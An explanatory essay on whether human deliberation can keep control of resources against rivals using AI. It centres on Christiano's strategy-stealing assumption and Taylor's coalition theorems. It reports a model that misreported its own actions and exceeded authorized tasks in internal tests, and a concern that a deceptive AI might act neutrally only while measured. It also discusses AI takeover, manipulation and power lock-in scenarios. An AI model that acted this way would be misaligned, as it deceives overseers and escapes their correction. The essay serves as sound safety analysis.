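# Can human deliberation stay in control under competition from AI-driven rivals?

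## What does it mean to keep human deliberation in control, and what could it cost?

Deliberation is the process of thinking, learning and talking with one another to work out what we value and what we should do. It tends to be slow, and societies have sometimes taken centuries to change their minds about a moral question. Powerful AI makes this slowness a practical problem because AI systems may come to do most of the work of earning money, building infrastructure and fighting wars, faster than any human debate. People who want to settle their values before spending their resources would then have to compete with rivals who act without deliberating first.

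Human deliberation stays in control if the conclusions people eventually reach still decide what happens to a large share of the world's resources. This requires that people keep those resources and that their conclusions be their own, not planted by a rival.

### Aligned AI and flexible influence

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls an AI aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants. By this definition, a human assistant who mistakenly buys apples for an employer who prefers oranges is still aligned, because the assistant was trying to serve the employer. An unaligned AI pursues some other goal. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano gave the stock example of a system that aims for a lot of paperclips in the long run, while humanity wants to flourish.

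This definition is deliberately narrow. It covers getting an AI to try to do the right thing, which Christiano separates from figuring out which thing is right. A person with a perfectly aligned AI may still not know what to do with it.

In the meantime, such a person can ask for what *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) calls flexible influence, meaning resources and power whose holders can decide later what to use them for. Money and computing hardware are mostly flexible in this sense. A parliamentary manoeuvre that exploits obscure rules to favour one set of values is not, because whoever makes it must already know which values to favour. In the discussion below the essay, Christiano gave a sample instruction for an AI whose user is undecided: "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". The assumption in the title is, roughly, that a group of people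 can gain as much flexible influence as an unaligned AI of similar size can gain by any strategy.

### The alignment tax

An aligned AI can take more money, developer time and computing power to build than an unaligned one, and it can perform worse. These disadvantages are usually called the alignment tax, as in the entry *Alignment Tax* in the wiki of LessWrong, a forum that has hosted much of this debate. If the tax is zero, nobody gains by skipping alignment. In the worst case the entry describes, aligning a system destroys all its performance, and people must choose between unaligned AI and no benefit from AI at all. The actual tax is presumably somewhere between these extremes.

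Engineers can measure part of the tax directly. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as the difference between two test scores:

$$T = S_{\text{before}} - S_{\text{after}}$$

Here $T$ is the tax, $S_{\text{before}}$ is the model's score on a set of general tests before safety training, and $S_{\text{after}}$ is its score on the same tests afterwards. A model that scored 80 before and 77 after would have a tax of 3 points. The formula leaves out the effort of doing the training, so *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also counts how complicated a method is to implement. It argues that developers are more likely to adopt methods with a low tax.

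Keeping humans in control can also slow developers down. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that OpenAI shelved the model's October release in September 2026. In internal tests, the model had sometimes misreported its own actions and gone beyond the tasks it was authorized to do. "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," said Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems. OpenAI's main competitor, Anthropic, launched a new model the same day, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. We cannot infer from one shelved release how far a careful developer falls behind over the years, or whether it falls behind at all.

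### Two actors with the same AI

Suppose two actors start with equally capable AI systems and the same number of factories and data centres. Each could be a country, a company or some large group of people.

The deliberating actor tells its AI to earn, build and defend, and to keep its people informed and able to correct it. Researchers call an AI corrigible if people can correct it. The people decide on final goals themselves, taking decades if they need to, and their AI shields them from manipulation.

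The rival settles the matter this year by writing a constitution. It gives its AI the goal of spreading a society under that constitution as far as possible, and lets the AI persuade anyone, including the deliberating actor's citizens.

The rival in the example need not be wicked or have lost control of its AI. Its AI may be perfectly aligned with the people who wrote the constitution, who stopped deliberating early. The example would change little if the rival were an unaligned AI with a goal nobody chose, since it too would have nothing left to decide. Because both sides have equally capable AI, the comparison leaves out the alignment tax. Any handicap that remains for the deliberating side comes from deliberation itself or from the values of the people deliberating.

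### Labour, values and deliberation

The question of whether humans can compete with AI combines several questions, which a division by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith helps to separate. When parents hire a security guard to protect their children, the guard supplies the labour, the parents' care for the children directs it, and the children are what is valued. One person often fills all three roles, as when someone works to support herself, so it is easy to assume that a person who can no longer sell her labour has lost the other two roles as well.

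Human labour probably cannot compete in the long run. Carlsmith expects machines eventually to do almost every job more efficiently than a biological human could, and he thinks any plan that needs human workers to stay economically important would have to restrain competition severely. But the parents already relied on a guard, and their children would be just as safe if a machine replaced that guard. Human values can therefore compete through AI labour, provided AI works as well for those values as for any others.

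Keeping deliberation in control requires more. Suppose the parents have not agreed on what kind of life they want for the family and want ten years to decide. The guard now has to protect both the savings and the parents' freedom to change their minds, without a final purpose to work from. In the two-actor example, the rival's constitution might express thoroughly human values. If that rival won, human values would have competed successfully even though human deliberation had lost.

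Decoupling means arranging matters so that the outcome of deliberation does not depend on the competition around it. The separation is never complete, because people who spend years in a contest are changed by it, even if machines do the fighting. Carlsmith himself finds the idea of separating values from labour strange.

### Four ways to fall behind

The deliberating actor's AI may plan less well because it answers to people. In the comments on Christiano's essay, Wei Dai argued that people make all kinds of mistakes about how to reach their own goals, and that an AI which respects those mistakes will do much worse than one which understands the goals and optimises for them. If he is right, the AI's decisions would be worse even if people answered its every query within a second. Some writers hope to avoid this problem through indirect normativity, which means defining the AI's goal as whatever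 a specified process of deliberation would conclude.

The actor may also grow more slowly. Even an AI that plans flawlessly has less to reinvest if it must keep a human population alive and comfortable.

The deliberating actor's people can be manipulated. Christiano points out that if an AI takes its goals from whatever a certain person wants, an attacker can change what that person wants instead of killing them. Manipulation is a separate danger because the deliberating actor could match the rival in wealth and planning, never lose a battle, and still end up spending everything on the rival's constitution.

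Finally, people's values may rule out winning moves. An AI that cares only about paperclips can threaten to release an engineered plague, but people who want to keep humans alive cannot easily make the same threat in return. This problem comes from what people value, so they would still face it if they stopped deliberating.

A remedy for one of these problems can make another worse. The surest protection against manipulation is to talk to outsiders only under strict controls, but people who do that give up much of what they could have learned from them. Quick decisions would help with growth, but they leave less time to notice a bad argument.

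### Why anyone would accept the cost

People do not yet know what they want in the long run, which is why Christiano wants influence to be flexible. History gives some reason to take that ignorance seriously. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) observes that since the beginning of agriculture, most people have lived in societies with some mixture of slavery, the subjugation of women, brutal punishment and rigid rank by birth. Often it was not obvious at the time, even to the victims, that these arrangements were wrong. The paper attributes them to prevailing moral beliefs rather than scarcity, so greater wealth alone would not have ended them. If an actor had fixed its AI's goal in one of those centuries, it would have fixed those beliefs too.

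Writing a moral outlook into AI would be no safer today. Moorhouse and MacAskill go through a range of current moral outlooks and find that, according to almost every one, a catastrophe is under way. For opponents of abortion, it is the more than 70 million abortions a year; for cosmopolitans, the millions of children who die of easily preventable diseases; and for most religious views, the many people who follow the wrong faith or none. These outlooks cannot all be right. If an actor wrote any one of them into its AI today, the result would be a grave error according to most of the others.

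A vaguer goal, such as making people's lives go well, has the same difficulty. Some philosophers hold that wellbeing consists in good experiences, others that it consists in getting what one wants, and others that goods such as knowledge and friendship count in their own right. For now these theories have much the same practical implications, since money, education and health serve all of them. But a civilisation able to design new kinds of minds would have to choose between them. It could fill the future with beings in constant bliss who know nothing and have no friends, which would be a triumph according to one theory and an almost total waste according to another.

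How much a single error matters depends on how the parts of a good future combine. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest treating a future's value as the product of many factors. For example, if five factors are each scored from 0 to 1, a future with four perfect scores and one score of 0.1 has an average of 0.82 but a product of only 0.1. Not everyone will accept multiplying the factors. On the view they call easygoing liberalism, material abundance and personal freedom already bring a future most of the way to the best available, so someone who holds that view has less to fear from an early decision. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the view is probably wrong, though they admit that their own position is not intuitively obvious.

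An early mistake would matter less if later generations could correct it, as they often have. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives reasons to doubt that they always will. Until now, rulers have died and have had no dependable way to choose their successors' values or build institutions that stay loyal to their aims. AI could remove those limits. A dominant power that wanted to make a constitution permanent could train an AI to enforce it, put the police and the army under that AI's control, and store copies of the AI in many places. The AIs in daily use might drift from their original goals as they learned, so the power would periodically reload the original to check them. The essay also gives the hypothetical example of Stalin in the 1950s having an AI that closely imitated his personality and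 filling every Politburo seat and army post with copies of it.

Even without a dictator, generational turnover could stop changing moral views. Those views may change partly because young people grow up without their parents' convictions. If most new minds are AI systems whose preferences somebody designs, the designers can pass on their own convictions intact. All this is conjecture about technology that doesn't exist yet, and the essay claims only that such events are likely enough to plan for. The constitution also depends on a ruler whom no outside power can remove, so the rival in the two-actor example would first have to win, or at least keep its share.

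Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) concludes that societies should aim for a good position from which to choose and leave the destination open. Similarly, a teenager with no career in mind can still see the point of an education. One such position is the long reflection, a stable period, safe from catastrophe, in which people debate what a good life is before they commit themselves. This period would itself need protection, and an AI that can guard a constitution forever could presumably guard a debate too.

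People can deliberate for a long time and still converge on a mistake. The case for waiting is that they can keep correcting themselves while they wait, and its strength depends on how much influence they lose by doing so. If an actor deliberates for fifty years and keeps nine tenths of the influence it would otherwise have had, waiting looks worthwhile. But an actor that keeps only a thousandth will be able to change very little, even if its conclusions are excellent.

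## Why might undecided actors keep their share of influence?

An actor loses less by waiting to choose a final goal if it can meanwhile gain influence as quickly as a rival that has already chosen one. In September 2019, Christiano argued that it can do so about as quickly if its AI is aligned.

### From 99% of resources to 99% of the future

Suppose unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. The humans can be divided into 99 groups, each with as much as the AI. If each group is also as good as the AI at gaining influence, the hundred parties differ only in what they want. By symmetry, each should expect the same share of influence over the future, so the humans together should expect 99%. Christiano took this reasoning from Jessica Taylor, who had proved versions of it for particular kinds of game.

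The arithmetic is short. Let $a$ be the share of long-run influence that the AI can expect and $h$ the share that each human group can expect. All the shares add up to one:

$$99h + a = 1$$

If each human group does as well as the AI ($h = a$), the AI gets 1/100. If each does only half as well ($h = a/2$), the AI gets 1/50.5, or about 2%, leaving the humans with about 98%. A large majority can therefore survive a considerable one-off handicap, though a handicap that compounds every year is more dangerous.

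In the example of two actors with the same AI, a deliberating actor that starts with half the resources should end with half the influence. By the same reasoning, an actor that starts with a thousandth of the resources can expect only a thousandth of the influence, however wisely it deliberates.

Rohin Shah, who summarised the essay for an alignment newsletter, agreed that humans with aligned AI, 99% of the resources and no infighting would probably keep their 99%. He was less sure how the world would get there. He mostly worried about developers failing to solve alignment and deploying their AI anyway, in which case he expected unaligned AI to end up with most of the resources. Humans might start with 99% if people had mostly solved alignment but somebody still built an unaligned AI, by accident or out of malice.

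*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* begins with the present, when humanity holds all the power. For AI to end up with all of it, people would first have to give some up irreversibly, presumably by mistake. No such mistake is needed when the rival is another group of people with aligned AI, because groups with different values already hold resources.

### Why the influence must be flexible

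The symmetry argument depends on the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that human groups can do as well as the AI. Christiano assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a human group of similar size has an analogous strategy that would bring it a similar amount of flexible influence.

Christiano claims that a group can postpone choosing its purpose and still match a rival's influence. Without the word "flexible", the assumption would be much easier to satisfy and much less useful. A group could satisfy it by writing its own constitution this year and telling its AI to spread it, but the group would then have influence only for a purpose it had chosen in a hurry.

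In Christiano's main example, an aligned AI can make money exactly as an unaligned AI would, but put it in a different bank account. If an AI whose goal is to make paperclips would make money by designing and selling a better battery, an AI working for undecided people can sell the same battery. The two plans differ only when somebody spends the profits. He thinks most kinds of resource gathering work this way.

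Some strategies give influence to other people instead. A person might prefer to do business with those who share her values, so that the whole group prospers. Someone else can copy this strategy only if his values are at least as common as hers, so a minority can't copy it from a majority. Political rules can also favour particular values, as in the parliament with obscure procedures. In that case, a group may have to keep the option of setting up a different parliament, and Christiano is unsure whether even that would be enough.

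Resources can also lose their flexibility. Wei Dai considered a rival that gets things useful to itself by using up things people would later have wanted. An aligned AI that copied this plan would leave its users with plenty of resources, but not the ones they wanted. He set the objection aside because Christiano had described the arrangement as temporary, with people settling on something better, perhaps within a thousand years, before they reached most of the universe's resources.

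### Why shares of influence matter so much

Christiano thinks the long-run outcome depends mainly on which outcomes are possible and how much influence supports each set of preferences. He thinks our decisions now do little to change what is possible, because that depends mostly on distant stars that nobody can reach yet.

Speed is an exception, since a civilisation that spreads into space sooner will reach more resources. But a society loses very little by starting late, provided nobody else takes its place in the meantime. He points out that astronomical events take millions of millennia, while our decisions move the start of colonisation by decades. A fifty-year delay is one twenty-millionth of a billion years.

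Extinction is the other exception. If people avoid it, our choices mostly change how much weight different preferences carry. Controlling resources is one of the main ways people give their preferences weight today, so an AI that protects its users' resources also protects their influence over the outcome, whatever they eventually decide they want.

This picture also depends on powerful groups learning to avoid waste. Christiano expects them to do so eventually, because whenever an outcome is inefficient, there is some change that everyone involved would prefer. He admits that bargaining could still fail. Wei Dai replied that this amounts to saying coordination is easy in the long run, and that it could instead be hard, especially on a cosmic scale. If he is right, present choices may also affect how much there is to share, so an actor could keep its full percentage of a much smaller total.

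### Matching a strategy without seeing it

The word "stealing" comes from a proof in game theory that noughts and crosses can illustrate. If the second player had a plan that was certain to win, the first player could place a mark anywhere and then follow that plan as if she were second. Her extra mark could never hurt her. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such plan. The first player relies only on the fact that any plan available to her opponent is also available to her. She has to watch his moves to answer them, but she does not copy them or need to see him use the winning plan.

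*Disentangling Perspectives On Strategy-Stealing in AI Safety* (2021) explains this origin and warns that the proof almost never applies directly to AI. The proof concerns two players who take turns in a symmetrical game, while the contest over the future has many participants who act at once and differ in many ways. The idea that carries over is that if one side has a good strategy, the other may have an equally good one.

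In the discussion below Christiano's essay, Wei Dai suggested that an unaligned AI might follow a long-term plan too cryptic for the aligned AI to observe or understand. Christiano answered that the aligned AI does not need to observe the plan, because it uses whatever procedure the unaligned AI used to find it, with the same knowledge of how to gain influence. If a rival discovers an important fact about factories or financial markets, an equally capable AI should be able to discover it too.

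Wei Dai then asked how this could work when the unaligned AI is working towards a particular goal and the aligned AI has no long-term goal to put in its place. Christiano replied that the assumption was about exactly this case. Under it, good plans for shaping the long run should translate into good plans for gaining flexible influence, and the aligned AI would search directly for a plan to gain such influence. Even if it understood nothing about its user, it should do at least as well as if it looked for a strategy that serves many different long-term goals.

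Wei Dai proposed calling this "strategy matching", which is a better description, but he still doubted whether an AI that answers to people can search as well as one that does not. Matching also fails when people can see the winning plan but refuse to carry it out. Dai imagined a rival that gains resources by running large numbers of suffering minds, perhaps choosing this strategy because more scrupulous competitors will not copy it. Christiano was not sure that a rival could deliberately make its strategy impossible to copy this way.

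### A premise and a research goal

Researchers can use the assumption as a premise or try to make it true. Christiano intended it as a premise, so that he could argue that a certain AI design would lead to an acceptable outcome if the assumption holds. Wei Dai pointed out that people were also using the name for the goal of creating conditions under which aligned AI can keep up. Christiano agreed that the goal could use a name of its own.

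Wei Dai thought this goal was worth pursuing only if keeping up would get people most of what they want and the conditions were not too hard to create. Otherwise, he thought it would make more sense to seek a large enough advantage to stop anyone from creating unaligned AI, or to get the world's governments to stop it together.

He also noticed that people were confusing two claims: that humans can match a rival's influence, and that matching it will lead to a good outcome. People could keep their influence and still get a poor outcome. Christiano himself worries that people will not understand or care about the long-term future and will hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. If a good future requires many things to go right at once, 99% of the influence may bring much less than 99% of the value.

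Wei Dai gave the example of very important decisions that may have to be made before people have used much computing power, even if little time has passed. One such case is bargaining with distant civilisations, where learning about the other side can change one's own position. If people spent years racing for resources first, they might keep every resource and still decide too late. Lukas Finnveden replied that most computation should be harmless in this respect. For example, an AI could work out how to cool its hardware better without learning anything that matters to such a bargain.

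If both claims hold, alignment researchers have a much easier task, because they do not need to write a correct account of human values into an AI before letting it compete. An alignment method only has to avoid putting its users at a competitive disadvantage. Christiano calls these "lowered goalposts", and they are an important reason he thinks people can solve alignment.

### One AI serving many goals

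Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, applied the idea to a single AI. In *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* (2019), he calls a way of planning value-neutral if it does not tend to favour some goals over others. If people with different values, each with some resources, were given copies of an AI that plans this way, the division of resources among those values should stay roughly the same.

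An AI could fail this test while faithfully serving everyone who uses it. Suppose it is excellent at raising a company's profits but mediocre at making a town a better place to live. People who want profits would then gain influence relative to people who want a better town. Hubinger is particularly concerned about AI that works well only for goals that are easy to specify. For undecided actors to keep their share of influence, AI would have to be good at pursuing the goal "gain influence that we can use later". Otherwise, a rival with a fixed constitution would get more out of the same AI.

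Hubinger suggests a way to measure this. For each goal $y$ in a set $Y$, let $V_y(\text{AI})$ be the value achieved when the AI pursues that goal and $V_y(\text{nothing})$ the value when it does nothing. After putting the goals on a common scale, take the standard deviation of the gains:

$$N = \operatorname{SD}_{y \in Y}\left[V_y(\text{AI}) - V_y(\text{nothing})\right]$$

If the AI produces gains of 10, 10 and 10 for three goals, $N$ is 0 and the AI is neutral among them. If the gains are 10, 10 and 1, $N$ is about 4.2, and whoever holds the third goal will fall behind.

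The measure is only a starting point. One commenter noted that it penalises any capable AI if the set of goals includes impossible ones, such as building as many perpetual motion machines as possible, because no AI can make progress on those. Another worried that a deceptive AI would behave neutrally only while being measured. Hubinger replied that the test should examine the procedure inside the AI rather than its output, but he conceded that an AI that plans ahead might still cheat.

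We can learn about competition between different AIs by measuring one AI only if those AIs are alike. Hubinger expects most early advanced systems to be similar, since copying an existing design is easier than inventing a new one. Shah questioned whether neutrality was necessary. He asked why people could not tell an AI to hold back on pursuing the goals it understands until it has worked out the rest. He also doubted that researchers could cleanly separate an AI's planning from its goals, as Hubinger's test requires.

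### Eleven ways the assumption could fail

Christiano lists eleven possible failures, and Finnveden sorts nine of them by cause. Some arise because certain goals make it easier to gather influence, some because the contest is not zero-sum (one side's gain is not always another's loss), and some because people want more than long-run influence. Three of the nine have two of these causes.

| Possible failure | What could go wrong | Finnveden's grouping |
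|---|---|---|
| 1. AI alignment | People can build smart AI but cannot make it serve their goals. | Some goals are easier |
| 3. Other alignment problems | Institutions work better for some values than for others. | Some goals are easier |
| 9. Short-term unity and coordination | Actors with simple, explicit goals find it easier to cooperate. | Some goals are easier |
| 4. Human fragility | People must stay alive to decide what they want, so rivals can threaten them. | Some goals are easier; people want more than influence |
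| 5. Persuasion as fragility | A rival redirects an aligned AI by changing what its user wants. | Some goals are easier; people want more than influence |
| 6. Asymmetric persuasion | Some values are easier to persuade people of than others. | Some goals are easier; people want more than influence |
| 7. Value-sensitive bargaining | A minority wins concessions by threatening to destroy what everyone shares. | Not zero-sum |
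| 8. Recklessness | Actors who do not mind destroying the world can take risks that others cannot. | Not zero-sum |
| 11. Other preferences | People spend resources on things other than the long-term future. | People want more than influence |
| 2. Value drift over generations | Later generations want different things from those who came before. | Not grouped |
| 10. Weird stuff with simulations | Some of our influence may come through simulated civilisations, with unclear effects on strategy. | Not grouped |

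### A usable approximation?

Christiano concludes that strategy-stealing "isn't really true", but he considers it a good enough approximation to act on while people study how it could fail. He also points out that, in practice, when a minority does something harmful, the majority can often stop it instead of finding a matching strategy.

Many readers doubted that the approximation was good enough. On the essay's page, readers can enter a probability that people can basically act as if the assumption were true. Of the 23 readers whose answers appear there, 18 gave less than 50%, and the median was 28%. Finnveden gave 21%. The respondents were self-selected and may have applied different standards for a good enough approximation, so the poll shows only that Christiano's optimism was not widely shared among interested readers.

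People who doubt the assumption can still find it useful. In LessWrong's review of its 2019 posts, Hubinger praised it as a framework because the ways it fails help identify the problems people need to solve. Alex Turner, who works on how AI systems come to seek power, thought it was a useful concept, though he had not used it in his own thinking about alignment. He found the list of eleven failures a "grab-bag" and wanted more discussion of what they had in common.

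*Disentangling Perspectives On Strategy-Stealing in AI Safety* is more pessimistic. It considers the strategy-stealing assumption basically impossible to make true in practice, because that would require solving a long list of other problems first. It still treats the framework as a useful aid to intuition, especially when success depends on a single resource and the best way to get it is obvious. One commenter thought even this was too generous, because in his view Christiano's own list showed that the assumption was "more-or-less totally false" and not worth more time.

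Critics still complain that people cite the assumption as if it were a theorem, even though technological races are plainly not zero-sum. Defenders reply that they use it to ask where it fails and by how much. Some add that if alignment were almost completely solved, the contest would be close to zero-sum for anyone who cares mainly about resources in the distant future.

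## What has been proved about the share a majority can secure?

The mathematician John Nash devised the first strategy-stealing proof for Hex, a game in which two players take turns colouring hexagons on a board. Red wins by connecting the top to the bottom, and Blue wins by connecting the left side to the right. A full board contains exactly one of these connections, so Hex has no draws. Bodwin and Grossman (2019), in *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive*, sketch Nash's proof, which follows the same steps as the one for noughts and crosses. Suppose the second player had a winning plan. The first player could open anywhere and then follow that plan herself, colouring any other hexagon whenever the plan called for one she had already coloured. The second player therefore cannot force a win. Because Hex has no draws, this means the first player has a winning strategy, which does not follow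 in noughts and crosses because that game can end in a draw.

The proof requires that both sides have the same options and that an extra move never hurts. Modern Go doesn't meet the first condition, because the second player receives compensation points. Chess doesn't meet the second, because in some positions a player would rather pass than make any legal move.

Nash's proof also doesn't show what the winning strategy is. Bodwin and Grossman studied games in which strategy stealing guarantees that a winning first move exists. For the broad class of games that includes Hex, they proved that finding such a move is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Some games in the class are easy, but in general, knowing that a good strategy exists is little help in finding it.

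### Taylor's unit-sum game

Christiano's argument about shares of the future rests on a different result, which has many players who act at once. Jessica Taylor, in *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*, describes a contest in which each of $n$ players chooses an action from the same list. Player $i$ then receives a share $s_i$ of some prize. The share depends on everyone's actions $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and on a fact about the world, $x$, that the players may not know. No share is negative, and together they make up the whole prize:

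$$s_i(x, a_1, \dots, a_n) \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(x, a_1, \dots, a_n) = 1$$

The game is symmetric if relabelling the players changes nothing. If Ann and Bob trade actions, they also trade shares, and everyone else's share stays the same. For any reordering $p$ of the players:

$$s_i(x, a_{p(1)}, \dots, a_{p(n)}) = s_{p(i)}(x, a_1, \dots, a_n)$$

The symmetry formula in Taylor's post has an indexing error that also appears in the economics literature. Ham (2013), in *Notions of Symmetry for Finite Strategic-Form Games*, showed that with three or more players the faulty formula implies that all players receive the same payoff in every outcome. Each player would then always get $1/n$, which would make Taylor's first theorem false and her second trivial. Her proofs use symmetry in the ordinary sense, so they still hold when the formula is corrected.

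The unknown fact $x$ comes from an example in Taylor's earlier post, *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user’s behalf*. In ten years the sun will turn either green or blue, nobody knows which, and each solar panel absorbs only one of the colours. An AI is buying panels for a user who has no opinion about which colour it will be. If 60% of all panels bought are green-absorbing, the AI can spend 60% of the user's budget on green and 40% on blue. A user with a tenth of the world's panel budget will then own a tenth of the working panels whichever colour the sun turns. She could get a larger share if she knew the colour, but she keeps her tenth without knowing it. Taylor thinks the same method could cover disagreements about which times or parts of the universe matter most, which is why it interests people who are undecided.

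### A majority can take almost everything

Taylor's first theorem is about coalitions, which are groups of players who choose their actions together. For any number of players and any small number $\varepsilon$, there is a symmetric unit-sum game in which every coalition with more than half the players can get at least $1 - \varepsilon$ of the prize.

Her proof constructs such a game. The players each pick a number from 1 to $k$, where $k$ is at least $1/\varepsilon$, and those who picked the most popular number split the prize equally. A majority coalition draws one number at random and all its members pick it, so that number is certain to win. An outsider who doesn't know the draw has a $1/k$ chance of matching it. If he does match it, he shares the prize with more than half of all the players, so he gets less than $2/n$. There are fewer than $n/2$ outsiders, and together they can expect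 less than:

$$\frac{n}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{k} \cdot \frac{2}{n} = \frac{1}{k} \le \varepsilon$$

With a thousand numbers to choose from, 60 players can hold the other 40 to less than a thousandth of the prize, no matter how cleverly the 40 play.

This depends on secrecy, because if the 40 learned the number, they could all pick it too and collect 40% of the prize. Taylor thought a large coalition would struggle to keep the number secret, since a small group can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse.

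In some games, though, the majority does not need to keep its plan secret. *Synchronous vs. asynchronous coalitions in multiplayer games, with applications to guts poker* (Buck, Babyak and colleagues, 2024) analyses a game called odd man in, in which three players each show one or two fingers. If two match, each of them pays one unit to the third. Suppose two players team up and always show different numbers. The third player must match one of them, so he pays every time, even if he knows exactly what they will do. If the payoffs are rescaled into shares of a prize, the unmatched partner gets the whole prize and the third player gets nothing.

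These are particular games, and a minority can do well in others. For example, the investor with a tenth of the solar panels kept her tenth without the support of a majority. But a minority that does not know which kind of game it is in has no guaranteed share.

### A large coalition can copy a small one

Taylor's second theorem is the one that resembles strategy stealing. Suppose a coalition is at least $m$ times as large as all its opponents together, where $m$ is a whole number. If it knows its opponents' policy, it can secure an expected share of at least:

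$$\frac{m}{m+1}$$

A policy here is a set of probabilities for choosing actions, so the coalition has to know the rival's probabilities but not which action the rival will actually take.

The proof is short. Let the rival have $r$ members. The coalition divides itself into $m$ teams of $r$ members, and each team rolls its own dice with the rival's odds. Any players left over may do anything. There are now $m + 1$ groups of the same size, all acting on the same policy, and by symmetry all of them expect the same share $e$. Together they cannot receive more than the whole prize:

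$$(m+1)\,e \le 1$$

The rival therefore expects at most $1/(m+1)$, and the coalition gets the rest. The argument holds for each value of $x$ separately, so the coalition doesn't need to know what colour the sun will turn.

The teams act independently, so only members of the same team have to coordinate, and they need no more coordination than the rival has. Taylor pointed out that this removes the worry about spying, because a small coalition could keep any secret the large one keeps.

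For a hundred players, the theorem gives these figures:

| Coalition | Rival | Whole copies of the rival | Share the coalition can secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1 | 99 | 99% |
| 70 | 30 | 2 | 66.7% |
| 67 | 33 | 2 | 66.7% |
| 66 | 34 | 1 | 50% |
| 60 | 40 | 1 | 50% |
| 40 | 60 | 0 | nothing |

The coalition's guaranteed share matches its share of the players when its size is an exact multiple of the rival's, as at 99 to 1. Otherwise some members are left over and the guaranteed share is smaller. At 67 to 33, if one player leaves the coalition for the rival, the guaranteed share falls from two thirds to a half.

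### Why a majority can fall short of its proportion

Sixty players cannot always get 60%, so the drop is not just a weakness in the proof. A commenter on Taylor's post first took the theorem to mean that a majority can expect at least a proportional share, and Taylor agreed, but the commenter then found a counterexample.

A five-player game shows how a majority can fail to secure a share proportional to its size. Each player picks red or blue, and those who picked the less popular colour split the prize equally. (If all five pick the same colour, each gets a fifth.) Two players team up, one picking red and the other blue. Even if the other three know this, they can get at most half the prize, though they make up three fifths of the players. If all three pick blue, the lone red player takes the whole prize for the pair. If two pick blue and one picks red, red wins with one player from each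 side, so the two sides each get half. The other choices are mirror images of these.

The same strategy works at any size. Suppose 40 players face 60 in a game with 40 colours, where the least popular colour wins and colours tied for least popular all win. The 40 each take a different colour. Putting three people on every colour would take 120 players, and there are only 100, so a winning colour has at most two people on it. One of them is from the 40, so the smaller side gets at least half. With 30 players against 70 and 30 colours, a winning colour has at most three people on it, and the 30 get at least a third. These figures match the table, so Taylor's bound is tight, meaning that no better guarantee can hold for every symmetric unit-sum game.

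The larger side falls short of its proportional share because its leftover members have to crowd in with somebody, and crowding lowers payoffs in this game. Crowding also hurts in some real contests, for instance when several firms build the same product for a market that can support only one. In other contests, numbers are an advantage, and a majority will do better than the bound. The shortfall shrinks quickly as the rival gets smaller. A coalition of 989 facing 11 makes 89 whole copies and secures 98.9%, almost exactly its proportion. Rounding therefore matters in a contest between large blocs, but hardly at all in Christiano's case of humanity against an AI with 1% of the world's resources.

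### Does the world have a fixed total?

In Taylor's game the prize is always the same size, and her earlier post gives a reason to think of the long-run future this way. Setting aside the danger that the world is damaged so badly that nobody can ever settle space, she expects the share of the universe that humans can reach to roughly match their share of power when settlement begins.

If the total can shrink, part of the proof still works. Each of the $m$ teams expects the same amount as the rival, so the coalition gets at least $m$ times as much as the rival, though that may be very little. For example, if the rival's policy is to burn down a forest to sell the charcoal and 99 teams copy it, they will own 99% of the charcoal, but the forest will be gone. The theorem applies even less to a rival that threatens to destroy what everyone shares.

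### Are the players interchangeable?

Symmetry requires that what a player gets depend on what the player does, not on who the player is. In a contest over real resources, a "player" would be something like a fixed quantity of money, land or computing power, so a large country would count as many players. A unit of resources whose owner has to feed a population, or whose AI incurs an alignment tax, is not interchangeable with one without these burdens.

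The proof shows how much a handicap of this kind costs. Suppose each copying team gets only a fraction $f$ of what the rival gets. The coalition's guarantee falls to:

$$\frac{mf}{1+mf}$$

If $f$ is one half, a coalition of 99 against 1, like the 99 human groups in Christiano's argument, loses very little. But a coalition of 70 against 30 secures 50% instead of 66.7%, and one of 60 against 40 secures only a third. The formula describes a single round, so it leaves out handicaps that compound every year.

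### Must the coalition know its rival's policy?

Taylor's coalition already knows the policy it copies, but a real rival has good reason to hide its plans. By her reasoning about spying, the larger side may also find it harder to discover those plans.

If everyone knows the rules and there is no hidden fact $x$, the larger side doesn't need to know the odds with which the other side will pick each action. This follows from John von Neumann's minimax theorem, which covers contests between two sides with a finite number of actions and a fixed total to divide. In such a contest, a side that chooses its own odds first and lets the other respond can secure as large a share as it could if it knew the other's odds. Buck and colleagues apply the theorem to one player against a coalition of all the others. They find that the coalition can always hold the single player to a fair share or less, and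 typically to less.

The coalition needs a shared secret instead. Buck and colleagues show this with odd man out, the reverse of the earlier finger game, in which the odd player pays one unit to each of the two who match. If two players toss a private coin and both show the result, the third player is odd half the time and loses one unit per round on average. If the two have to choose independently, the third player breaks even. So a majority can either know the rival's odds and copy them, or keep its own coordinated choices hidden, but it may not be able to do either against a rival who is good at both spying and hiding.

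Minimax is also less useful when the future is uncertain. Suppose the sun could turn any of 99 colours, and the prize is split equally among those who bet on the right one, or among everyone if nobody did. A coalition of 99 that doesn't know how its one rival has bet might place one bet on each colour. If the rival has bet on the right colour, he takes half the prize. Had the coalition known his bet, all 99 members could have copied it and kept 99% of the prize whether he was right or wrong. An undecided actor facing an uncertain future therefore has a strong interest in knowing what its rivals expect. Christiano's answer is that an aligned AI can rerun the rival's method of finding plans. This is meant to supply the knowledge without spying, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

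### Can an action be copied from a different position?

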